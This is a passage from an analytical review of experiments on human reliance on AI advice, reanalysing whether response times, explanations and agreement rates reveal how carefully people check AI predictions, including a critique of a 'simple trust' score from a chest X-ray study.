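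One would expect equal times if people read each explanation at the same pace and then decided on other grounds. Equal times are evidence against using reading time to measure error-checking, but they don't prove that nobody checked. If a third of clinicians noticed a flaw and spent six more seconds on it, the average for flawed explanations would rise by only two seconds, which is easy to miss when decisions take about 40 seconds. Quick dismissals could also cancel out slow ones. The clinicians' answers did depend on the quality of some explanations. With a heat map and text together, they were 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, so they seem to have taken in something about quality without slowing down.

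Response times did vary with errors in an experiment where people had something independent to check against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a language model to help answer yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The model's answer came alone or with an explanation, links to three web sources, or both.

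| Shown with the answer | Time, AI right | Time, AI wrong | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 s | 53 s | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 65 s | 63 s | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 74 s | 83 s | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 78 s | 86 s | 80% | 77% |

Sources alone added 11 seconds when the AI was right and 30 when it was wrong, a significant difference (p = 0.002). They also reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. People clicked on a source in about 28% of cases whether the AI was right or wrong, so the extra time on wrong answers didn't come from more frequent clicking. If only the people who clicked took longer, they spent about 40 extra seconds when the AI was right and nearly two minutes when it was wrong. That would fit 45 participants' comments that they had rejected the model's answer when a source contradicted it.

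In the top row of the table, people agreed more often, and faster, with the AI's wrong answers than with its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so a wrong answer from the AI usually matched what participants already believed. Here again, people were fast because the choice seemed easy.

### When time hardly changes

In the same experiment, explanations had no significant effect on time. The explanation for the Brazil question is about 80 words long and takes an average reader 20 seconds, but explanations raised average times by only 2 seconds when the AI was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. Many participants may have skimmed. They may also have saved time by typing fewer follow-up questions. About 70% of participants without an explanation or sources wanted to ask the model one, compared with 28% of those with an explanation,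 and typing it may have counted towards the time, which was measured until they clicked to continue.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had found no significant effect on response time in an earlier experiment with short explanations. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 50 cases without AI help, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation was an if-then rule that listed just enough facts about the case to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were.

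Average response times did not differ significantly between the three conditions, F(2, 294) = 2.13, p = 0.12. An imprecise experiment could produce this result even if the effect were large, but the published statistics allow us to estimate how large it could be. People took 1.6 seconds longer on the income task, probably because its case descriptions were longer, and that difference has an F of 28.52. Together, the two F values imply that the average response times of any two conditions differed by at most about 0.8 seconds. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably less than 1.5 seconds.

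An average reader would need 2.5 seconds to read a ten-word rule. Either many participants skipped the rules, or the rules saved them some time on the case. Skipping is plausible because, of the 200 people who saw predictions, 80 said they had decided from the facts of the case and didn't mention the AI. Only 16 said they had mainly followed it.

The rules didn't measurably change people's decisions either. Predictions made people more accurate on the income task, but adding the explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy further, and people followed the AI about as often with or without it. In the 2025 experiment, explanations also left response times about the same, but they increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. An explanation can therefore influence decisions without much change in response times.

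Alufaisan and colleagues also compared fast and slow participants. On the income task, participants were about one percentage point more accurate for each additional second they took on average. On the reoffending task, slower participants were no more accurate. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate, but the difference between the tasks suggests that extra time helps only when the case contains useful information. The AI was also less accurate on the reoffending task, at about 69% compared with 84% on the income task.

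### When an explanation replaces reading

Explanations save the most time when people would otherwise have to search through long documents. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to decide whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. One group had no help, and another saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with a short explanation, both based on the same paragraphs.

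People took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, a saving of about 90 seconds. The paragraphs totaled about 1,880 words, which would take nearly eight minutes to read at an average speed. People must therefore already have been skimming them for the relevant sentence, and the explanation replaced most of that search.

| Accuracy | No help | Paragraphs | Explanation | Both |
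|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% | – |
| Explanation's verdict right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Explanation's verdict wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% |

Average accuracy was almost the same with the explanation as with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people with no help. Like the clinicians, they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many wrote that a wrong explanation had looked convincing.

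The fourth group, who saw the explanation and the paragraphs together, took 2.7 minutes per claim. The ten-second difference from the group with paragraphs alone could easily be chance in groups of 16. In this study, the explanation saved a minute and a half when it replaced the paragraphs but saved no time when shown with them. The fourth group mostly based their judgments on the paragraphs, and the explanation seems to have been extra material.

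The similar averages also depend on how often the AI was right, which was 78% of the time. If p is the AI's accuracy, the table gives

accuracy with explanation = 87p + 35(1 − p)

accuracy with paragraphs = 79p + 54(1 − p)

Accuracy is the same with the explanation and with the paragraphs when the AI is right about 70% of the time. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the formulas give 84% with the explanation and 78% with the paragraphs. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a better model's explanations. That is uncertain, because the experiment used GPT-3.5, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Still, the calculation shows how people can be faster and more accurate on average with an explanation while accepting more of the AI's errors, so average accuracy is the wrong measure when their job is to catch those errors.

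*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main pattern with a different task. Its 162 participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against a language model's explanation, without access to the article.

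Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the AI's answers overall (A) and how often their judgments were correct (C). When a judgment is simply "correct" or "incorrect" and a known share w of the answers is wrong, these two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted wrong answers:

acceptance of wrong answers = (A − C + w) / 2w

With the explanation, A was 86.5% and C was 80.8%, which gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

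| Checked against | Average time | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but discernment was about 65 points with the article or the paragraphs and only 39 with the explanation. The three paragraphs saved nearly 13 seconds per answer with no loss of discernment. The explanation saved another 8 seconds, but people accepted about three times as many wrong answers as with the paragraphs. The harm occurred mainly with answers that combined several pieces of information, such as lists of threats to an animal. For simple facts such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

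The time saving may be smaller than it looks, because the averages include only correct judgments. About 85% of the explanation group's correct judgments came from accepting right answers, compared with about 74% in the group with the full article. If people accept a right answer faster than they catch a wrong one, that higher share lowers the explanation group's average time. The researchers also removed articles that participants had finished in under 30 seconds and most of those where they hadn't opened the supporting information, so the times mostly leave out people who didn't check at all.

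### Keeping the evidence within reach

People in the explanation groups of both studies couldn't consult the source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave its 208 participants that option. They saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to open two documents that the AI had used. For each claim, they decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% with one, depending on its type.

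These clicks are more direct evidence than response times that explanations replace reading. But explanations did not significantly increase people's reliance on the AI. People used its wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% and 39% with the two types of explanation. This result is more favourable to explanations than the earlier one, in which people who had both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were right only 43% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helps people assess the AI's output critically. Their participants may also have found it easier to be cautious because they could ask for more research without having to say that the AI was wrong.

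Designers can also cut the time people spend searching without showing them the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten kinds of help for people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checking AI was least confident. The AI was correct on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of people working alone. Search results and selected quotations improved people's judgments without causing overreliance, but people followed the AI too often when they were also shown its verdict and confidence.

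The benefit faded as people gained practice. Eventually even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that pointed people towards an answer became harmful. This may be because experienced checkers had learned to find good evidence themselves, which would leave less for the AI to do. If so, a time saving measured in a one-hour study with new participants may shrink once people do the task every day.

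## Testing whether response time predicts reliance

To find out whether the people who took longer were the ones who caught the AI's mistakes, researchers need to know how long each decision took, its outcome, and what the person thought before seeing the advice. Comparing the average times of groups that saw different explanations can't show this.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts reliance only when the first answer and the advice differ. With two possible answers, that leaves four outcomes:

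| | Person switches | Person keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI wrong, first answer right | Overreliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

A response time could predict whether people switch without predicting whether they switch in the right cases. Switching in the right cases matters more for catching errors.

### The dropout experiment

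In their dropout study, Spillner and colleagues recorded all the data needed to test whether response time predicts reliance. They had planned the study to compare workflows and kinds of explanation, and decided to analyse response times in detail only after seeing how quickly many participants answered, so the timing results are exploratory.

Participants saw a table about a student at a Portuguese university, including grades, family background, tuition payments and debts. They predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. Each person did this for 15 students and never learned which answers were right. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 saw only the prediction, 74 also saw the important facts highlighted in the table, 63 saw a bar chart and 74 saw a text.

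All three explanations were based on how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards graduation or dropout. But the text, which ChatGPT wrote from the importance values, also gave reasons that the chart did not. In the paper's example, ChatGPT speculated that a stable economy may have helped the student find part-time work.

The groups also came from two rounds of data collection. The first round included the no-explanation and highlighting groups. For this round, the researchers chose the "AI" predictions in advance and worked out importance values to match. The second round added the chart and text groups and used a real model, whose training the researchers limited so that it would be right as often as the first "AI". Comparing the text group with the no-explanation group therefore also means comparing two rounds with different AI systems.

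The researchers analysed how long people took to give their second answer, using a logarithmic scale, which turns effects into ratios and gives less weight to a few very slow responses. They also analysed how often people switched answers when the AI disagreed with their first one. Both columns below compare each explanation with no explanation.

| Explanation | Time for second answer | Odds of switching (95% interval) |
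|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

The odds of switching are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. If 40% of people switch without an explanation, the odds are 40 to 60. Multiplying these odds by 6.5 gives 260 to 60, which means 81% of people switch. In this example, the share of people who switch about doubles, and the interval corresponds to shares from 57% to 94%.

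People took four times as long with the text, but most of them probably didn't read all of it. The printed example has about 265 words, which would take an average reader 67 seconds. The average second answer took 13.2 seconds across all four groups. Even if the other three groups had taken no time, the text group could have averaged only about 50 seconds.

Response times also varied a lot for reasons the analysis didn't capture. A participant one standard deviation slower than average took about 1.5 times as long as the average participant on comparable trials. The same participant's time typically varied from trial to trial by a factor of about two in either direction, so one fast response is weak evidence of how a person usually works.

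### Agreement cuts the time in half

Participants took 54% as long to give their second answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed (95% interval 48% to 62%). This was one of the clearest results in the study, and Spillner and colleagues found it with every kind of explanation and also when the AI gave no explanation. It fits the idea that people slow down when two answers conflict.

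Difficult cases could also produce such a difference, since people are more likely to disagree with the AI on them and to answer slowly. That explanation looks weaker than usual in this study because the analysis allowed each of the 15 student records its own typical response time, and these times hardly differed after it accounted for the other factors. A record one standard deviation slower than average took only about 9% longer. Individual participants may still have found different records hard.

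*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) provides some evidence from an experiment that varied disagreement directly. Participants received an AI's advice, and some also saw another person's opinion. They took longer when these peers agreed with the AI less often. The difference between high and medium agreement was small (0.10 standard deviations), but extra reading doesn't explain it, because both groups had a second opinion to read.

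Because agreement affects time so strongly, an average over all trials can change when nobody has become more or less careful. Suppose a second answer takes 10 seconds when the AI disagrees and 5.4 seconds when it agrees. If the AI agrees with 60% of first answers, the average is

0.6 × 5.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.2 seconds

If it agrees with 80%, the average is

0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.3 seconds

The average response time falls by 13%, although people spend exactly as long as before on each kind of trial. Agreement could rise because the cases are easier, the AI is more accurate or participants have improved at the task. A hospital that replaced its AI with a better one might see this drop and wrongly conclude that its doctors had stopped checking.

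Pooling agreement and disagreement trials also makes acceptance look faster than rejection. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, people agree with the AI in 60 and switch to its answer in 17 of the other 40, or 43%, which is close to the rate in the dropout study. Agreements take 5.4 seconds and disagreements take 10, so the 77 acceptances average 6.4 seconds and the 23 rejections average 10. Response time in disagreements is unrelated to switching in this example, but a researcher who saw only final answers and times would find that fast responses predict acceptance.

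Random assignment solves part of the problem. If participants answer once before seeing any explanation, the explanation can't change how often the AI agrees with that first answer, so agreement rates should differ between groups only by chance. But the size of an effect on average response time can still depend on the agreement rate. An explanation that adds 5 seconds to trials where the AI disagrees, and nothing to the others, raises the average by 2 seconds at 60% agreement and by 1 second at 80%. Reporting the two kinds of trial separately would show the 5-second increase in both cases.

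In the experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first answer, so every response time after advice comes from a disagreement. In an earlier test with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed, and in the dropout study people did so in only 0.68% of such cases. But participants knew that any advice they saw would contradict their answer, so they could start reconsidering before they had read it. Their times may not match those of people who see advice on every case.

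### Longer times and changes of mind

In the dropout study, participants switched in 42.9% of disagreements. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), a discernment of 14 percentage points. The time they took to give their second answer did not significantly predict whether they switched (odds ratio 1.13, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.32, where 1 means no relationship).

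The analysis used natural logarithms, so that ratio applies to a response about 2.7 times as long. Spillner and colleagues describe it as a 13% increase in the odds for each doubling of response time, but a doubling corresponds to an increase of about 9%. If 40% of people who take a given time switch, a 9% increase in the odds means that 42% of people who take twice as long switch. Even if the relationship is real, knowing the response time would barely help a researcher guess who had switched.

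The researchers point out that the slowest kinds of explanation, charts and text, also changed the most minds. Their content or apparent authority seems a more likely reason than the extra time people spent on them, because charts and text still had large effects on switching when the analysis held response time constant.

The results for people with experience of AI also show how little response time may reveal. Those with experience took about as long over the second answer as those without (ratio 1.02, interval 0.80 to 1.30), but the two groups treated the text explanations very differently.

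| Participants who saw text | Switched when AI right | Switched when AI wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 points |
| Experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 points |

People without experience followed the text almost regardless of whether the prediction it supported was right. People with experience followed it less often and more selectively. Experience significantly reduced the effect of text on switching, but the researchers didn't test whether it made people more selective, and some of these percentages must come from small numbers of cases. But with bar charts, people with experience switched to wrong predictions 59.0% of the time and to right ones 53.0% of the time, so experience didn't protect people from wrong predictions in general.

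Response time could still be linked to good judgment despite its weak relationship with switching, because the analysis pooled right and wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right in half of all disagreements. People who answer quickly switch 40% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. Slower people switch to right advice 55% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time. Both groups switch 40% of the time overall, so response time doesn't predict switching, but the slower group has a discernment of 30 points and the faster group has none. To detect this difference, researchers would have to test whether the effect of time on switching differs between right and wrong advice.

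### Quick answers that were right

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that participants who answered very quickly were clicking at random. With only two options, random clicks would be right about half the time. The table gives accuracy by response time.

| Time taken | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 s | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 s | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 s | 63.4% | 72.7% |
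| Over 20 s | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Even the fastest answers were far more accurate than guessing. Across all trials, accuracy rose significantly, from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The researchers concluded that people who looked at an explanation for only a few seconds took the task as seriously as those who looked for longer.

They also say that accuracy did not vary with response time. This fits the first answers, but final answers that took more than 20 seconds were 8 points less accurate than those that took less than two seconds. The slow answers probably included more disagreements, so this gap doesn't show that thinking for longer made people less accurate.

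As a rough check, the published switching rates imply that the AI was right in a little under two-thirds of disagreements. People switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the disagreements where it was right and kept their own right answer in 66% of those where it was wrong, so about 55% of their final answers to disagreements were correct. Accuracy must have been higher when the first answer and the AI agreed, perhaps around 80%. At those rates, accuracy would be 75% in a set of trials with 80% agreement and 67% in a set with 47% agreement. A difference in agreement like this could account for the whole decline. The text explanations may also have contributed, since they produced many of the longest response times.

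*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern. People spent more time on cases where the AI was wrong than on cases where it was right, but they were still less accurate on them. A longer response time can therefore be a sign that people are finding a case difficult, and they may still get it wrong.

The most striking evidence that people hadn't read the AI's explanations came from the second round, when the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention question, 87% failed this hidden check.

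But the instruction was in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the right answer. The AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read its explanation. Some may also have read the instruction and ignored it, because it told them to give an answer they knew to be wrong. The check shows that most participants either missed the instruction or ignored it, but not that they would have skipped an explanation for a prediction they disagreed with.

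A better check would put instructions in several explanations, some for predictions that match the participant's first answer and some for predictions that contradict it. The instructions could ask people to click on a particular word, so that following them wouldn't mean choosing a wrong answer. If many more people found the instruction when the prediction contradicted their answer, that would support the researchers' later view that people read explanations when they expect to learn something from them.

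### Longer times under raised stakes

If long response times reflected careful checking, people who take longer because a decision seems important should be harder to mislead. Johnson (2025) found the opposite in an experiment where 52 people diagnosed invented X-rays with advice from an AI that gave no explanations. One group had low stakes and the other had higher stakes. The images came from BLOCKIES, a system that creates simulated diagnostic tasks.

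The group with raised stakes took longer and overrelied more, but in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. One possible reason for the difference is that people solving the mazes could trace the AI's route and prove that it went through a wall, while the X-ray advice came without reasons, so people could only look at the image again. People who are anxious about a mistake may also prefer to share the responsibility with an AI. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

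Johnson also examined how time related to reliance within the groups. The outcome was whether people rightly kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. The odds ratio was 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the interaction between time and stakes, which measures how much the effect of time differs between the groups. Johnson interprets this to mean that, under raised stakes, people who deliberated longer increasingly deferred to wrong advice.

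The numbers don't support that reading. The row for stakes has the label "Stakes (high)", which suggests that the low-stakes group is the reference group. In that case, 3.09 is the effect of time for people with low stakes, and the effect for people with raised stakes is

3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99

An odds ratio of 0.99 is almost exactly 1, so time was unrelated to keeping a right answer. The value of 0.32 shows that the relationship was much weaker under raised stakes than under low stakes. It would describe growing deference only if it were the effect of time in the raised-stakes group alone.

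To see how much this matters, suppose that people who take a certain time keep a right answer in 40% of cases. The next table shows how often people would keep a right answer if their time were one unit longer on the scale used in the analysis.

| Group and calculation | Odds ratio for time | Keep right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 3.09 | 67% |
| Raised stakes, correctly combined | 0.99 | 40% |
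| Raised stakes, if 0.32 were the whole effect | 0.32 | 18% |

Researchers can code two groups in several ways, and the published ratios mean something different under each. But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on which group is the reference.

| Low stakes coded as | Raised stakes coded as | Effect of time, low | Effect of time, raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.09 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 3.09 |
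| −1 | 1 | 9.66 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 5.46 | 1.75 |

Under all of these codings, the effect for the raised-stakes group is about 1 or clearly above 1. None of them shows growing deference to wrong advice.

An estimate near 1 doesn't prove that time was irrelevant, because a study of 52 people can't measure such a relationship precisely. Multiplying the confidence intervals for 3.09 and 0.32 doesn't give the interval for the combined effect, since the two estimates depend on each other. The easiest way to get the correct interval is to rerun the analysis with raised stakes as the reference group, so that the odds ratio for time is the effect in that group.

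When stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, as we would expect if longer times reflected checking. But response times weren't assigned, so more careful or more skilled participants may have been both slower and better at the task. The result therefore doesn't show that making people wait would help, even when stakes are low.

In the group comparison, the slower group overrelied more. The two odds ratios show that slower decisions went with better resistance to wrong advice within the low-stakes group but not within the raised-stakes group. A researcher who used response time as a measure of care would have drawn a different conclusion from each comparison.

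### When changing an answer takes time

People can also take longer because they have decided to follow the advice and need time to enter a new answer. This problem is easiest to see in a much larger experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026). In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, they studied how people revise a belief when they don't know how an AI works. DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here means the process that produces the advice.

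In the experiment, 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that the person shown was over 21. A message then gave an AI's judgment that the person was "more likely" to be over or under 21, and participants could move the slider before submitting a final probability. A $6 bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, and the payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Removing 68 rounds in which people ran out of time left 60,252 pairs of answers.

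The slider records whether people move towards the advice and how far. In 78.6% of cases, they didn't move. The average change was largest when the advice contradicted a confident opinion. When participants had given a probability of 10% or less and the AI's advice was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had given at least 90% and the advice was "over 21", the average change was less than one percentage point.

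The researchers tested whether response times predicted these changes. They compared answers that started from similar probabilities and received the same recommendation, so the results don't simply reflect people slowing down when the AI disagreed with them. When people took longer to respond after the advice, they were more likely to change their answer and tended to change it by more. If the analysis used natural logarithms, as is usual, a response that took twice as long was associated with a 21 percentage point higher chance of a change, compared with an average chance of 21%, and about 7 more points of movement on the slider, compared with an average of 8.

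These relationships are strong, but Kovach and colleagues warn against reading them as causal, because the decision whether to move the slider, and how far, partly determines the time after advice. Suppose everyone considers the advice for 3 seconds and moving the slider takes another 1.5. People who keep their answer would take 3 seconds, and people who change it would take 4.5. Longer times would then predict changes very well, even though everyone had thought for equally long.

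Such small differences matter because the responses were short. The average time from the first answer to the second was 3.6 seconds, which included reading and closing the message, moving the slider if necessary and submitting the answer. In the dropout study, participants chose between the same two options again, so switching probably took little more physical effort than keeping the first answer. This may partly explain why the relationship with time was so much weaker there.

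The researchers also considered whether people had left the slider alone only to save effort. They looked at cases where the AI confirmed a person's confident opinion and the person changed nothing. The median time after the first answer was 2 seconds and the mean was 3.0 seconds. They took this as a sign that people still spent time on the decision. But two seconds isn't much evidence of thought, because participants had to close the message and submit the answer in any case.

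Logging when the slider first moves would separate some of these activities. If someone looks at the recommendation for 4 seconds, starts to move the slider and submits 2 seconds later, the first 4 seconds are a better measure than the full 6 of how long they considered whether to change their answer. The measure would still be imperfect, because some people may start moving the slider before they have decided how far to move it.

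The analysis of response times measured how far people moved their estimates, but larger changes weren't necessarily improvements, and it didn't test whether slower answers were more accurate. If a probability above 50% counts as a judgment that the person was over 21, the AI was right about 76.3% of the time, and people's accuracy rose from 61.8% before its advice to 66.2% after it. Moving further towards this AI would usually have helped, but with a less accurate AI, the same relationship between time and movement could mean that slower people were making more mistakes.

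### Time spent before the advice

The time someone takes for their first answer doesn't have this problem, because they can't yet be reacting to the advice. In the dropout study, people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.70 to 0.97). A first answer that took twice as long went with about 13% lower odds of switching, so a switching rate of 40% would fall to about 37%.

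Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to answers they had thought about in detail. People may instead have stuck to their slow answers because they had better reasons for them, but this is less likely because first answers that took more than 20 seconds were no more accurate than those that took less than two. If attachment is the cause, a two-step workflow could encourage people to think harder at first and then make them too reluctant to accept good advice.

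In the face experiment, the first response time by itself did not predict whether people changed their answer (p = 0.54). When the researchers added the time after the advice to the same analysis, however, a longer first response went with significantly fewer changes. This reversal comes from the fact that people who are slow before the advice also tend to be slow after it. The two results fit together as follows:

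−0.009 = −0.110 + 0.298 × 0.34

The first number measures how the first response time relates to changing an answer when the analysis includes no other time. The second measures the same relationship when the analysis also includes the time after the advice, and 0.298 measures how that later time relates to changing an answer. The value of 0.34, calculated from the other three, measures how much the later time increases with the first. It implies that someone whose first response takes twice as long takes about 27% longer after the advice.

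Holding the later time constant therefore means comparing a generally slow person who spends 3 seconds on the advice with a generally quick person who spends the same time on it. Three seconds is a short look for the slow person but a long one for the quick person. The slow person may change their answer less often because they paid less attention to the advice than usual, rather than because they were attached to their first answer.

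The dropout analysis also included both times, so the same doubt could apply to its result. But the later time had little effect on switching, and the relationship between the two times was weaker. The same calculation gives −0.197 + 0.121 × 0.234, or about −0.17, so leaving out the later time would have changed the result only slightly. The two experiments do seem to differ. One reason could be that the dropout result covers only disagreements, while the face result covers all trials. The tasks may also matter, since people can build up reasons for an answer by studying a table of grades and debts, but may have little more than an impression after looking at a face for four seconds.

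## Scoring trust by the speed of agreement

Some researchers combine speed and agreement in one score, so that quick agreement with an AI counts as strong trust. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues proposed such a score in 2024, after an experiment with physicians reading chest X-rays. They call it "simple trust" and define it as the percentage of alignment with the AI's advice, or divergence from it, per second. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slower decision either way gives a score near zero. They interpret the score roughly as "reliance without verification".

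The simplest formula that fits this definition gives each decision the score

score = 100 · d / t

where t is the time in seconds, and d is 1 if the physician follows the advice and −1 if they reject it. Someone who accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, someone who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10, and someone who accepts it after 50 seconds scores 2.

The term "simple trust" comes from philosophy. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, say that a person simply trusts an AI if they are willing to rely on it for some goal and don't plan to gather or process any more information about whether it can achieve that goal. The person needn't believe that the AI deserves this trust. Their examples include a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel without speaking the language, and someone who delegates a task because there is no time to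 check. Simple trust is an intention, so a researcher who infers it from a fast response is making a reverse inference.

### The chest X-ray experiment

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarizes the study. Of the 220 physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each judged eight cases with a simulated AI assistant, whose advice was correct on six and incorrect on two.

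The physicians first read a short patient history and studied the X-ray on their own. When they were ready, they clicked to see the AI's advice, which came with one of two kinds of explanation. One group saw boxes on the X-ray around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with text saying that the AI had found the two images similar. Physicians could then accept, modify or reject the advice, and they could reopen the X-ray viewer at any time. Response time measured how long they considered the advice before moving on.

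| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, advice correct | 18.97 s | 22.65 s |
| Average time, advice incorrect | 19.55 s | 23.50 s |
| Diagnosis right, advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Diagnosis right, advice incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians spent about 17% less time on advice with boxes, according to the statistical model. Boxes also made them significantly more accurate when the advice was correct. When the advice was incorrect, the researchers found no evidence that the kind of explanation affected accuracy (p = 0.39).

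The simple trust score was 1.37 higher with boxes when the advice was correct (adjusted p < 0.001) and 1.32 higher when it was incorrect (adjusted p = 0.03). The researchers concluded that boxes might help physicians accept correct advice but also increase overreliance on incorrect advice. RSNA opened its press release by warning that physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray.

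The physicians clearly relied on bad advice, since about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong when the AI was wrong. The evidence that boxes made this worse is much weaker. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with boxes than with typical examples, based on 191 and 238 diagnoses respectively. The published standard errors for these two figures are about 1 point each, which matches dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 1,735, the number of measurements in the whole study. Using the number in each group instead gives standard errors of about 3 points. A rough 95% interval then runs from 11 points less accurate with boxes to 6 points more accurate, even before accounting for each physician contributing two of these diagnoses.

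The same figures give a rough estimate of how well physicians told good advice from bad. Assuming that every physician who missed the right diagnosis followed the AI's wrong one, those shown boxes followed correct advice 92.8% of the time and incorrect advice 76.4% of the time, a difference of about 16 points. For those shown typical examples, the difference was about 11 points. So although boxes produced higher trust scores, they may have left physicians slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

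### Testing the score with numbers

The score can be higher for one display just because people need less time to look at it. A physician shown a typical example has to read some text and compare a second image with the original X-ray. A box directs attention to one place on an X-ray the physician has already studied. The difference of about four seconds could easily come from this extra viewing.

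Suppose 75% of physicians follow incorrect advice with either display, which is close to the share of wrong diagnoses in both groups. The next table uses the average times from the experiment. The third column is the percentage who agree divided by the time. The fourth uses the formula above, which subtracts the 25% who disagree before dividing.

| Display | Time | Agreement per second | Agreement minus disagreement, per second |
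|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 19.55 s | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Typical example | 23.50 s | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Typical example, less 4 s for viewing | 19.50 s | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Both ways of counting give boxes a score about 20% higher, although physicians follow the bad advice equally often. If looking at the second image takes four seconds, subtracting that time removes the difference.

In one case from the experiment, response time affected the trust score more than agreement did. The X-ray showed a collapsed left lung, but the AI incorrectly suggested pneumonia to some physicians. Four of the 19 who saw boxes still made the right diagnosis, as did 7 of the 39 who saw a typical example. If all the others followed the AI, then 79% followed it with boxes and 82% with the example. The average times were 14.6 and 23.9 seconds, respectively, so the formula gives scores of about 4.0 and 2.7. The group that followed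 the bad advice slightly less often therefore gets a score almost 50% higher. These groups are too small to show which display is safer, but larger groups with the same rates and times would get the same scores.

A quicker display lowers the score when physicians reject the advice more often than they follow it. If only 40% follow it, the average score is negative, and dividing by a shorter time makes it more negative. The score is −1.0 with boxes, the quicker display, and −0.9 with typical examples. The boxes would therefore appear less trusted, even though agreement was again the same for both displays.

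This matters most for the result with incorrect advice, where the score differed significantly between the displays but accuracy did not. Physicians were faster with boxes whether the advice was correct or not, so a difference in viewing time could produce a significant difference in the score without any difference in overreliance. In the table above, time alone creates a gap of 0.4 or 0.6, compared with the published 1.32. Time could still account for half or more of the published gap, because the table uses averages, which can't reproduce a score calculated separately for each decision.

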